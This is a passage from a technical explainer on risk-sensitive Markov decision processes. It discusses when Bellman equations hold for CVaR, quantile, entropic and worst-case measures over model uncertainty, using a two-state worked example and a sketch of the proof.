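| 0.75 | 1 | the quarter that pay −600 and another quarter that pay 600 |

The share is one half in each case, so a policy that sees only the state and the level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. The conflict extends over wide ranges of α, not just these three values.

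Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about, and they say the accumulated-reward method has the same restriction. The advice is sound for policies that track y. But the recursion for U does not contain α, which the planner uses only to choose w, so a single table of shortfalls works for every risk level if it covers enough targets. In the example, the best targets are 0 at α = 0.25, 200 at α = 0.5 and 600 at α = 0.75. The agent reaches the first state with a different amount still to earn in each case, and the table can hold a different action for each amount.

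### Risk measures over models

All of this concerns an agent with one trusted model. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that accepts ordinary chance but worries about the model. The transition probabilities are themselves random, with a known distribution. The agent computes its mean return under each model and applies a risk measure ρ to the results:

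value of a policy = ρ( E[Z | model] )

Several familiar objectives have this form. If ρ is a quantile, the objective is percentile optimisation. If ρ is the lowest value the distribution allows, the objective is that of a robust MDP. If ρ is the mean, the agent is neutral towards the uncertainty. The problem again has two versions, one in which the model stays fixed for the whole episode and one in which it is redrawn at every step.

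The natural Bellman equation applies ρ at each state to the one-step calculation:

V(s) = ρ( Σ P(s, a, s′) · (r + γ·V(s′)) )

Here P is random and V(s′) is a number that the agent has already computed. Benyamine and colleagues ask which measures make this equation give the true value of every policy in every problem in a broad class. In that class, the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others, and any mixture of two possible models is also possible. These restrictions make the equation easier to satisfy, because without them even robust MDPs can violate it.

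Their main theorem covers monotone measures that depend only on the distribution of the mean returns, including CVaR, quantiles and entropic risk. If the model stays fixed, the equation holds only for the worst case and the best case. If the model is redrawn at every step, it also holds for the mean. This is true both for evaluating fixed policies and for finding the best one. By contrast, the 2015 equation for CVaR of the return worked for evaluating fixed policies but not for choosing among them.

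#### A two-state example

The failure of the mean is the most surprising result, because an agent that averages over models is not averse to anything. Benyamine and colleagues demonstrate it with an example that has two states and no decisions. The agent earns one point for each step in the start state. After each step, it stays there with probability X or moves to an end state, where it earns nothing more. X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and stays fixed throughout the episode. The discount factor is 1/2.

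For a given X the mean return is 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + … = 1/(1 − X/2). Averaging over X gives 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. The Bellman equation would instead multiply the average probability of staying, 1/2, by the average value of staying:

1 + ½ · ½ · 2 log 2 = 1 + (log 2)/2 ≈ 1.347

The result is too low because the probability of staying and the value of staying are linked. An agent that is still in the start state after one step is probably in an environment with a high X, where it can expect to stay longer. If X were redrawn at each step, this link would disappear, and the equation would correctly give 4/3.

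The same calculation is possible for other measures:

| Measure applied to the uncertainty about X | True value | Right side of the Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (X = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 1/2 | 1.151 | 1.144 |
| Median (X = 1/2) | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Mean | 1.386 | 1.347 |
| Best case (X = 1) | 2 | 2 |

The median passes, as would any other quantile, because the return always rises with X, so the same value of X gives the quantile throughout. The theorem rules out an equation that works in general, but one may still hold for some problems.

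#### Why so few measures qualify

The proof builds small MDPs in which the Bellman equation forces ρ to obey simple algebraic rules.

1. Suppose the agent moves with a known probability p to a state whose value X is uncertain. The true value is ρ(γpX), and the equation gives γp·ρ(X). So scaling an uncertain quantity has to scale ρ by the same factor. Entropic risk fails here.
2. Suppose the agent may move to either of two states whose values X and Y are uncertain and independent. Then ρ(X + Y) has to equal ρ(X) + ρ(Y). CVaR fails here. If X and Y are each uniform between 0 and 1, each has a CVaR of 0.25 at level 1/2, but their sum has a CVaR of 0.67, because low values of one often meet higher values of the other. Quantiles fail too, since the 20 per cent quantile is 0.2 for each variable and 0.63 for the sum.
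3. A theorem by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues from 2024 shows that any monotone measure with the addition rule is a weighted average of entropic risks with different values of θ, including negative values, which mean a liking for risk, and the two infinite extremes.
4. Multiplying a quantity by c has the same effect on its entropic risk as changing θ to cθ, apart from the scale. The scaling rule therefore requires the weights to stay the same when every θ is multiplied by c. Only three values of θ do not move: zero, which is the mean, and the two extremes, which are the worst case and the best case.
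5. Suppose the agent moves with an uncertain probability X to a state with an independent uncertain value Z, and neither is ever negative. Then ρ(XZ) has to equal ρ(X)·ρ(Z). This rules out blends of the three remaining measures. Half the worst case plus half the mean, for instance, gives 0.25 for a uniform variable between 0 and 1. The product of two such variables should then score 0.0625, but it scores 0.125.

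That leaves the three pure measures, and the two-state example removes the mean when the model is fixed. (The theorem in step 3 concerns all bounded random quantities, whereas the MDPs here produce only those whose possible values form an unbroken interval. Benyamine and colleagues bridge the difference by adding a little noise.)

They also prove a version that replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, so that a small change in the quantiles changes ρ only slightly. By the addition and scaling rules, ρ(X) equals ρ of the average of n independent copies of X. As n grows, that average converges to the mean of X, so ρ has to be the mean. The worst case and the best case are not continuous in this sense, so with a fixed model only the mean remains.

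### Ways round the theorem

The theorem applies to Bellman equations on the original states, with measures that depend only on the distribution. Benyamine and colleagues point to three ways to avoid it.

An agent can enlarge the state, as it can for the CVaR of the return, but here the enlargement may have to be very large. When the model is fixed, even an agent that only averages over models faces an NP-hard problem, and Benyamine and colleagues cite a proof that this is true with just two equally likely models. The agent can infer from past observations which model it is probably in, so the best action can depend on the whole history. By contrast, planning for the worst case over a suitable rectangular set takes polynomial time for a given discount factor.

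Nested measures restore the Bellman equation, but they can assign different values to two policies with the same distribution of total returns if their rewards arrive in a different order. This makes a nested value hard to explain to anyone who has to approve the policy.

Gradient methods do not need a Bellman equation and work whenever the agent can estimate the gradient. But they usually search among stationary policies, and when the Bellman equation fails, there may be no optimal stationary policy.

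RASR applies entropic risk to chance and model uncertainty together. It measures the risk of the return itself rather than the risk of the mean return under each model, so it is not an exception to the theorem.

### What this means for choosing an objective

Both sets of results limit when plain dynamic programming works, but they allow different exceptions. For risk in the return, Benyamine and colleagues cite earlier proofs that entropic risk, with the mean as its limiting case, is essentially the only measure of the total that has a Bellman equation on the original states. Entropic risk fails for uncertainty about the model because the agent then multiplies uncertain values by uncertain probabilities, whereas the rewards in a return are only added together.

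| What the designer wants to control | Planning on the original states | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk of the return | works, with a clock if there is discounting | not needed |
| CVaR of the return | fails | track the accumulated reward |
| Nested CVaR | works | not needed |
| Worst mean over a rectangular set | works | not needed |
| Mean over models, redrawn at each step | works | not needed |
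| Mean over models, fixed for the episode | fails | track the history, or approximate |
| Quantile or CVaR over models, fixed for the episode | fails | approximate, for example with gradients |

A designer who trusts the model but worries about unlucky outcomes can optimize static CVaR with moderate extra computation. Adding one number to the state is enough to find the best policy, and the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP. There is little reason to use the risk-level equation for this unless the accumulated reward is too awkward to track. In that case, the designer should measure the CVaR of the resulting policy separately.

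A designer who fears a wrong model has a harder choice, because the error that matters most usually lasts for the whole episode. In that case, the worst case is the only cautious measure with a general Bellman equation, and it depends on which models are possible but not on how probable they are. Robust methods are often criticized for ignoring these probabilities, but this limitation comes from requiring dynamic programming, so another risk measure of the same general kind can't remove it.

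A designer can still use probabilities before planning starts, by discarding the least likely models and having the agent plan for the worst of the rest. The agent can then plan quickly, but the designer has to decide which models to discard without knowing which will affect the policy.
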